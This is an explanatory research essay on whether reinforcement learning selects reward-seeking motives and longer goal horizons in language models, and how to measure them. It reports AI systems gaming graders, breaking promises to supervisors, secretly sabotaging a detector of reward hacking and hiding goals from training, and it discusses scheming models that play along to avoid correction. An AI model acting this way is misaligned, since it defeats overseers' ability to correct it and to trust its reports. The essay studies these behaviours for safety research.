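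Geodesic then used two motives that produced the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Runs with different starting proportions of the two motives had indistinguishable training curves, yet the final models behaved well or badly in new situations depending on which motive had been more common at first. In small samples, chance early in training could also affect which motive became dominant. A long-horizon motive could therefore become dominant without earning more reward than its competitors, but only if it started out common or chance favoured it while it was still common enough to appear in the samples.

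A behaviour that is rare at first can eventually become the most common if it earns a higher reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and cheating always works. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns to solve the tasks honestly, then slowly moves to cheating. Geodesic's models cover only one task and, unlike real networks, give each behaviour its own score.

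*Physics of RL*, a post about reward-seeking, adds competition across many tasks. A reward-seeker habitually reasons about how to get a high reward and acts on that reasoning, whether it values the reward for itself or as a means to something else. The post's model makes the following assumptions:

- Each rollout either involves reward-seeking or doesn't.
- Both kinds of rollout could eventually reach perfect performance, and each improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.
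- Improvement in one kind doesn't carry over to the other.
- Both the habit and the skills carry over partly between environments, more so if the environments are similar.

On a single task, reward-seeking wins if it performs better from the start and the alternative doesn't improve too quickly, or if it starts level but improves much faster. With more tasks, it can win from a lower starting probability if it transfers between tasks at least as well as the alternatives. If it also has an initial advantage, the number of environments it needs falls roughly on a straight line when plotted against its starting probability on log-log axes. A rough explanation is that, under the ordinary softmax gradient, the time a rare behaviour takes to spread is about $1/(pD)$, so a behaviour that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments to reinforce it.

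The post calls its assumptions possibly unrealistic and suggests testing them on small language models, where researchers can set the initial advantage. A commenter objected that the post's model doesn't account for the extra reasoning about reward that reward-seeking requires. If reward-seeking depends on the same local skills as the alternative, an AI might do better to improve those skills and skip the extra reasoning. This resembles Redwood Research's point that a schemer's additional reasoning may fade.

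Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, turns such arguments into measurable quantities. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it in several reinforcement learning set-ups. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If developers spread a million rollouts evenly over 1,000 environments instead of ten, a trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 rollouts of practice instead of 100,000, while a strategy that works in all of them can still improve over the whole million.

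Training in varied environments favours general strategies over narrow ones. It could therefore favour a motive to scheme, which gives the model a reason to find out what each environment rewards. But it could also favour an ordinary wish to do tasks well, which gives the model the same reason. A general strategy can have a short horizon, so variety in training does not by itself favour long-term goals.

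### Evidence from training checkpoints

The best evidence about how motives change in a large model comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. To see whether a checkpoint cared what its grader rewarded, they changed its beliefs about the grader. One copy trained on invented documents in which the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. Another copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. If $R$ is the share of programs that use single quotation marks, the gap

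$$R(\text{grader wants single})-R(\text{grader wants double})$$

is positive if the model sides with the grader, and negative if it sides with users.

They repeated this for three coding habits and several pairs of authorities, and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations, using log-odds so that habits with very high or low rates would still count. The gap in the grader's favour trended upward over the run. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, which is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints simply learned the documents better.

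The late checkpoint was also more sensitive than the early one to what the grader rewarded when the task tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

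In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya had already reported on OpenAI's alignment blog that reasoning about rewards and oversight became more common during the same run. The run did not train on alignment tests, but the share of rollouts on such tests in which the model remarked that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. Even a rate of 2% is high enough for selection to act on. The rise on tasks outside the training set also fits the assumption that such reasoning carries over between environments. However, the model's actions did not consistently change with its reasoning. In one test where it reasoned increasingly about oversight, its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change, while across many tests the rate either rose or stayed similarly high. An increase in such reasoning therefore doesn't establish that a new motive controlled what the model did.

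These results are compatible with a gradual shift, but they don't establish one. Of the four main evaluations that Højmark and colleagues examined separately, two showed a nearly steady rise and two showed a smaller, less certain one. They measured honesty at only two checkpoints, one early and one late. Sudden changes at different times in different environments could look like a smooth trend in the average. In a simple gridworld, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) found that policies developed in abrupt stages. Conversely, a gradual rise could look sudden if checkpoints are infrequent, because under the ordinary softmax gradient a rare behaviour stays below 1% for almost the entire time it takes to spread.

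*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this trend when it applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In the toy models, the result can depend on how common reward-seeking was at the start and how varied the training was. This could explain the difference, but nobody has measured these quantities in both runs.

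Selection may also strengthen a motive only in the situations where it earned reward. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments it could find, many of them malformed or impossible. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks. It did no worse than the regular version on alignment tests without a grader, but when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible, it would do things it normally refused to do. Similarly, a model could have different goal horizons in different contexts, and training on one kind of task might change only some of them.

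A model can become more reward-seeking without its goal horizon getting longer. In Redwood Research's classic case, a reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode, so the coin collector could become a committed reward-seeker and still have a ten-minute horizon. The measure that Højmark and colleagues used does not distinguish such a model from one that pleases its grader to protect a later goal. The upward trend in o3 could therefore occur whether the model's horizon grew, shrank or stayed the same.

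## Tests of whether networks have intermediate goal horizons

Testing whether training lengthens a model's goal horizon requires measuring the horizon, and "horizon" can mean at least four different things in a neural network. For some of these, going from ten minutes to eleven is a small step that training doesn't reward, which is the premise of the objection from small steps. For others, the step isn't small, or training does reward it.

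### Four meanings of a longer horizon

A horizon could be a cutoff date, after which outcomes no longer count toward the model's goal. It could be a discount rate, which gives later outcomes less weight but never zero. It could be a concept of duration, which lets the model represent next year whether or not its goal covers next year. It could also follow from what the model counts as itself, since a goal that includes the coins of all the model's copies also includes the coins of copies that will run next year.

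| Meaning | An intermediate value | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff date | Coins count until the end of minute eleven | The model gives up one coin now for two in minute eleven, but refuses even a thousand in minute twelve |
| Discount rate | A coin loses half its value in an hour instead of ten minutes | The number of later coins that the model wants in exchange for one coin now grows smoothly with the delay |
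| Concept of duration | A pattern of activity for "an hour" that lies between those for "a minute" and "a day" | Researchers can read the duration from the network's activity, and changing that activity changes its answers about time |
| Scope of the self | Another copy's coins count half as much as the model's own | The model gives up one coin if another copy gains more than two, even when both copies run at the same moment |

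The objection applies most directly to a cutoff date, since a slightly later cutoff changes nothing that the model does inside the game.

A discount rate also affects choices within the game. Suppose the model gives a coin that arrives after $t$ minutes a weight of $e^{-\delta t}$. The average delay under this weighting is $1/\delta$ minutes, or ten minutes if $\delta = 0.1$. With that discount rate, the model chooses one coin now over two coins in eight minutes, because the two later coins have a combined weight of only 0.9. Training counts all coins equally, so this choice earns less reward, and the gradient favours a slightly smaller $\delta$. A smaller $\delta$ also gives slightly more weight to coins after the game ends.

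This pressure stops once discounting no longer changes any choice in the game. If the closest choice is between 20 coins at the start and 21 at the end, the pressure stops when the average delay reaches 205 minutes, about 20 times the length of the game. For the average delay to reach three years this way, the model would have to face choices in which waiting increases the number of coins by only one part in 158,000. Training would push toward a shorter horizon if the model could give up coins during the game for coins after it ends. Still, a model that discounts can reach a horizon well beyond the episode through small steps that training rewards, unless it also has a separate cutoff.

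It is easy to confuse these meanings in an experiment. In the example where an agent can take 1 point or give 10 to the next day's agent, one that gives may care about tomorrow, or it may count tomorrow's agent as itself. To tell which, researchers could offer the 10 points to another copy today, or to the same running agent tomorrow.

### Why reward cannot identify the horizon

Even a clearly defined horizon may leave no trace in the reward. Take again the coin collector that wants round gold things instead of coins, and suppose it knows that its developers can change its goal for another $D$ days. If the goal survives, the model expects to collect $c$ gold things a day afterwards. With a cutoff of $H$ days, it gains by playing along if

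$$c\,(H-D) > k,$$

where $k$ is the number of gold things it has to give up now to score well. With $D = 30$, $c = 100$ and $k = 50$, any horizon above 30.5 days is enough.

A model with a one-year horizon and a model with a thousand-year horizon therefore both play along in every game, collect the same coins and earn the same reward. Since both horizons predict the training record equally well, the record cannot change their relative probability:

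$$\frac{P(H_1\mid\text{record})}{P(H_2\mid\text{record})}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

If we initially thought the one-year horizon was five times as likely, we should still think so after a million games. Horizons of ten minutes and ten days are equally hard to tell apart, because neither gives the model a reason to cooperate with training. The coin reward doesn't favour one horizon over the other, though weight decay or training on other tasks might.

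Carlsmith points out that the choice between coins now and more coins later becomes an unreliable test once the model understands its training, because a model that wants coins over all time might protect its goal by refusing the larger, later offer.

Changing what the model believes about $D$ is more promising. If the model believes its developers can modify it for another five years, a one-year horizon no longer gives it a reason to pretend to cooperate, while a thousand-year horizon still does.

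### How one language model represents time

Researchers have started to look for horizons inside language models. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with four billion weights and 36 layers. The model answers without first writing out its reasoning, so the same words stay in the same positions when researchers compare prompts.

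They first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity. The best probe used layer 26 and distinguished short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy. A probe shows that information is present but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network used it, they ran the model on two prompts, copied the activity of one component from one run into the other, and measured how much the model's choice changed. They also used gradients to estimate the same effect for many components with less computation.

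Four sets of measurements pointed to layers 17 to 35, and the attention part of layer 24, which moves information between positions in the text, stood out in every method except the probes. Layers 17 to 35 make up more than half of the network, so the search narrowed the location only modestly. They also contain unrelated information. When the model worked through arithmetic with planted mistakes, a probe of these layers could detect with about 95% accuracy whether the reasoning so far contained an error.

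To see how the model arranges durations, the team recorded its activity on 4,588 prompts that offered a choice between an earlier and a later reward. The prompts covered 17 time horizons, from seconds to centuries. The team then looked for the directions in which the activity varied most. The horizons formed clusters ordered from shortest to longest, but this order was reversed at some positions in the prompt.

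The order became stable at the marker that closes the user's turn. At that point the activity showed the prompt's time horizon but not which option the model would choose. Over the next three tokens, attention turned this information into a choice, and the activity separated into a short-term group and a long-term group. Within each group, the horizons stayed roughly in order.

This is good evidence that the model represents intermediate durations, as any model that answers questions about time probably has to. It is much weaker evidence about the model's own goals, because the horizon in each prompt was part of the task. An adviser can understand a client's deadline without caring about the same period. The final split into two groups may also result from the question format, since a model that has to pick one of two options must end up with a signal for one of them.

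### Choices under a deadline

The same team tested how 30 models handle deadlines. Each model answered 960 questions about an investor who could have \$20,000 in six months or a larger sum, between \$100,000 and \$500,000, in ten years. Most of the questions also gave a time horizon. With a two-year horizon, for example, only the six-month option pays out in time. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option.

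| Stated horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

The gradual rise in the Qwen3-4B column consists mostly of mistakes, although it resembles a smoothly varying horizon. The correct figure is 0% for every horizon from one to five years. The model in the next column mostly picked options by their position in the list, since it kept its answer in at most 6% of cases when the researchers swapped the order. Someone who saw only its 50% average might mistake this for an intermediate horizon.

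Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the sudden switch in Claude Opus 4.7 to a simple rule, "under ten years, choose the short-term option", rather than to reasoning about the deadline. But a model that reasoned perfectly would switch at the same point, because the larger sum arrives after exactly ten years. Their stronger evidence for a simple rule comes from smaller Claude models, whose answers depended on the order of the options when the horizon was 20 or 50 years.

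The two Qwen models allow a rough before-and-after comparison, because they are the same size and the 2507 version is a later release that developers specialised for answering without written reasoning. The original showed a gradual curve, while the 2507 version made short-term choices at six months, chose by position from one to five years, and made long-term choices from ten years on. Further training can therefore change how a model handles time quite unevenly. However, the comparison covers only the two finished models, not the intermediate stages of training.

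### Discount rates from questionnaires

Psychologists often measure patience with a questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and more money later. They typically assume that an amount $A$ after $d$ days is worth

$$V=\frac{A}{1+kd},$$

so the amount loses half its value after $1/k$ days. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B had a $k$ of 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for people in an earlier study. The half-value delay was thus 400 days for the model and 77 days for the people, which suggests that the model is far more patient.

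A finer test undermines this conclusion. For each question, the team raised or lowered the later amount until the model changed its answer. The median $k$ was 0.018 (a half-value delay of 56 days) and the mean was 0.076 (13 days). The people did not take this version, so the comparison with them is only rough. When the model had to explain its choices, it sometimes turned down \$620 in a week for \$31 today. In one case, playing a heroin user, it refused \$924 later and accepted \$925, with almost the same explanation both times. These answers make it hard to say that the model has any particular discount rate.

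Larger models give steadier answers. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 models to choose for a user between \$100 now and various larger sums after a delay of one month to five years. The interest rate that best fitted each model's choices ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At these rates, a sum loses half its present value when it is delayed by roughly 18 years and 6 years respectively. All but one of the models scored at least 0.80 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with a single interest rate. Naming the user made no significant difference.

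These rates are close to what ordinary investments pay, so they may simply reflect sensible financial advice. In a separate test, Fish and colleagues told 15 of the models which interest rate the user wanted them to apply, and every model made the matching choice at least 94% of the time. A model that can switch to any rate on request seems to treat the rate as part of the task. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

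### A dial in the activity

Researchers can also change a model's apparent patience directly. For Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the model above, Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the network's activity over long-term answers and over short-term answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $d$. As the model answered new questions, they replaced the activity $h$ at one layer with

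$$h+\alpha d,$$

where a positive $\alpha$ should make the model more long-term and a negative one more short-term.

They then asked the model to choose between some money now and a larger amount later. Averaged over delays from an hour to ten years, the later amount had to be about 2.7 times as large for the unsteered model to choose it. The strongest short-term steering at layer 40 raised this ratio to 8.3, and the strongest long-term steering lowered it to 1.1. At a delay of ten years, the ratios under these two settings differed by a factor of more than 56. Steering with random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, and their direction did not consistently match the sign of $\alpha$.

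Steering also worked on the smaller Qwen model, multiplying the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4 at the best setting. At a slightly higher strength, the model's text became incoherent. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, although the probes had detected the preference best at layer 26.

The steering direction may capture more than time horizon. Mráz and Shenk warn that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, so steering could change the model's general style of advice. Both teams also switched off written reasoning before the answer. In *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), models without such reasoning often failed basic tests of consistent preferences, so it is unclear how far the steering results apply to models that reason.

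Even if steering could control a network's patience perfectly, that would not show that training can lengthen its goal horizon gradually. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so a smooth response to $\alpha$ shows only that one fixed network can give a range of answers. An engineer could make the change permanent by adding an adjustable vector to that layer and setting it to $\alpha d$. Varying $\alpha$ would then trace a continuous path through the parameters of the slightly larger network, but SGD would follow that path only if the reward rose along it.

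One result suggests that a more long-term outlook might sometimes improve a model's plans. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning multi-day trips, moderate long-term steering increased the share of common-sense checks that Qwen3-32B's plans passed. Short-term steering reduced it, and so did very strong long-term steering. If training rewarded such plans, a more long-term outlook could spread as a side effect, as feathers spread before they were used for flight. But the gain may come from a more systematic style of planning, and a model can plan a five-day trip well without having goals that extend beyond it.

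A goal horizon would have to influence what the model does across many tasks, even when the prompt doesn't mention time and when the model has to give up something else to act on the goal. Neither steering study tested for this.

### Goals with no horizon to extend

Some models' goal horizons may not be expressible in minutes. Carlsmith distinguishes calendar time, which defines the episode, from "model time". Model time might be measured in steps of a simulated game, tokens of text, or rounds of the model's own computation. A given number of these units can take different amounts of calendar time, because developers may pause training or run a simulation at different speeds, and users may wait hours before replying.

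Suppose an assistant learns to finish each task within 100 clicks. At one click per second, its horizon is under two minutes. If someone later has to approve every click, and each approval takes a day, the same horizon lasts more than three months. The horizon grows 86,400-fold in calendar time without any change to the weights, so training never had to reward an intermediate length. Carlsmith thinks uncertainty about how a model measures time makes beyond-episode goals more likely, since a goal stays inside the episode only if something limits it in calendar time.

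Other goals have no time limit. For example, a model might want its answer to a user to be honest and not care what happens as a result. Carlsmith still counts this as a goal within the episode, but the maths model's goal of having its problem solved can extend beyond it. Training could turn one kind of goal into the other by changing what the goal is about, and it is hard to see what an eleven-minute version of either would be.

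The step-by-step story also assumes that training can change the horizon without changing the rest of the model. Carlsmith describes this as a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-achieving engine", which immediately starts to pursue any new goal put in the slot. He doubts that human minds work like this. If a model's planning, memory and method for detecting when a task is finished all developed around short tasks, a longer horizon may require changes to all of them. A network with only some of those changes might play worse. The intermediate states would then lie in a valley, unless training could find a way around it, like the curved paths between image classifiers that use different methods.

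A long horizon could also come from the model's own reasoning. Carlsmith imagines a model with vague impulses in favour of gold coins, which perform well enough for much of training. When the model starts to reflect on them, it decides that it really wants as many coins as possible over all time, so its horizon goes from undefined to unlimited in one train of thought. He is cautious about this, because some people seldom reflect like this and many who do still choose short-term goals.

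### A wider sense of self

A change in what a model counts as itself might be a shorter route to a beyond-episode goal. An on-episode reward-seeker's goal is high reward in its current episode only, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker's goal is high reward for a larger group, such as all copies with the same weights. Both have reward as their goal and need the same understanding of training, so a small change to the weights that expands what the model counts as itself might be enough to turn one into the other. A model that schemes for an unrelated goal would also have to acquire that goal.

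Earlier stages of training may already favour the wider self. Much of the text that models learn from refers to an AI by its product name, as if all its copies were one individual, and developers often train the copies to share a stable character. Weak evidence also comes from a model that researchers deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. When asked to write instructions for a detector of such behaviour, it secretly made them less effective, even though nobody would use the detector on that episode.

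Whether reinforcement learning then narrows what a model counts as itself depends on how much episodes affect one another. In isolated episodes, a model can do almost nothing for its other copies, so caring about them wastes some reasoning but otherwise hardly affects its reward. If several copies work on the same software and each earns reward only for its own part, however, a copy that stops to help another loses reward. A similar conflict arises when developers train a model to confess, in a separate episode, to having cheated in an earlier one. A model that wants its later copies to be able to use the same trick may stay silent and get a lower score for honesty.

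A model under this pressure may end up with goals limited to its own episode, or it may learn to hide its wider goal until training is over, much like a schemer would. Hiding is harder for a reward-seeker than for a model with a goal such as making paperclips, because training constantly gives the reward-seeker chances to earn reward for its other copies, and each time it takes one, SGD can weaken that wider goal.

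One estimate from 2026 divides the possibilities for near-future reward-seekers as follows:

- 55% for on-episode reward-seeking
- 25% for beyond-episode reward-seeking that the model protects from training
- 20% for beyond-episode reward-seeking that it does not protect

The estimate favours on-episode reward-seeking mainly because near-future models will probably be bad at protecting their goals, their concept of self seems easy to change, and their training will probably include some interaction between episodes.

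These figures are informal judgements. The claim that the two motives are close together relies on how similar their descriptions sound, and Hubinger's account has the same weakness. If the claim is right, the objection from small steps is much weaker. A model that gives its other copies slightly more weight cares slightly more about all their episodes at once, whether they run tomorrow or in ten years, so its horizon never has to grow from minutes to years. The change earns no reward in isolated episodes, but the plateau may be narrow enough for side effects of other training to move the model across it.

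The same closeness makes it easy for training to reverse the change. A wide self also doesn't guarantee a long horizon in calendar time, since a model might care about all its copies but only about the rewards they get today.

### Longer tasks and longer goals

A model trained on short tasks can often complete longer ones, as in the Sudoku experiments by Kim and colleagues. Researchers sometimes call this horizon generalization, but it is a gain in skill, not a longer goal horizon.

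To separate skill at long tasks from goal horizon, researchers can vary the number of steps and the delay before the outcome independently. A 500-step proof that someone will read immediately takes a lot of skill but no concern for the future. Planting a tree in a game might take one click, but if the tree won't produce coins until next year, a model that cares only about the current game has no reason to plant it. If training improves the model's proofs but it still never plants trees, its skill has grown but its goal horizon probably hasn't.

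Skill still matters for scheming, because a model that cannot carry out a year-long plan gains little from wanting coins next year. Training on long projects could therefore make an existing long-term goal more influential without changing the goal's horizon.

### An experiment on checkpoints

Researchers could track how the goal horizon changes during training by running these tests on many checkpoints of one model. They would train a small open model on the coin game, save a checkpoint each time the number of training steps had grown by 10%, and repeat the run from several starting points. Runs with random rewards would show how much the measurements change when training doesn't favor collecting coins.

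At each checkpoint, the model would choose between in-game coins now and in-game coins later, with simulated delays from a minute to ten years. The coins would go either to the same copy of the model or to another copy. Some versions would give the delay in minutes and others in game steps, and each choice would appear in both orders to catch models that always pick the first option. The researchers would need about 800 trials at each of the two checkpoints for a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of patient choices to equal two standard errors.

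Researchers would also have to look at how choices vary between rollouts, because an average over many delays could hide the difference between a model with a single cutoff and one whose motive varies. A model with a single cutoff of one hour should, in nearly every rollout, accept a generous offer at a delay of 50 minutes and refuse it at 70. If the model instead follows a motive with a ten-minute horizon in half its rollouts and one with no time limit in the other half, it should accept about half the time at both delays.

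Once the model understands its training, the researchers could no longer assume that these choices reveal its goals. They could then adapt the method that Højmark and colleagues used to change a model's beliefs about its grader. They would train copies of a checkpoint on invented documents in which the developers can modify the model for another day, month, year or century, with a different period for each copy. The game would also contain round gold objects that reduce the score, so a model with the goal of collecting them would have to avoid them to score well. A model with a one-year cutoff should avoid them if it expects a month of further changes but not if it expects a century of them. The period at which it stops avoiding them would show roughly where its horizon lies, which the reward alone cannot show.

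A model that plays along in every version might have an unlimited horizon, or it might only be seeking reward. Experimenters could distinguish the two with another set of documents, stating that the developers will delete the model after the game whatever its score and that its score will not influence later models. A reward-seeker would still have a reason to play along, but a schemer would lose its main reason to do so.

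If the horizon grows step by step, the stopping point should move from days to weeks to months over successive checkpoints. If Hubinger is right, it should jump from very short to unlimited. If training strengthens a long-horizon motive that already exists, the two horizon lengths should stay the same while more rollouts follow the longer one.

Even a gradual increase in the horizon would not show that the coin reward caused it. To test this, the researchers could take a checkpoint from the middle of the increase and continue training from it twice, once with the coin game and once with only the model's other tasks. If the horizon grew equally fast in both runs, the coin reward would not be causing the growth.
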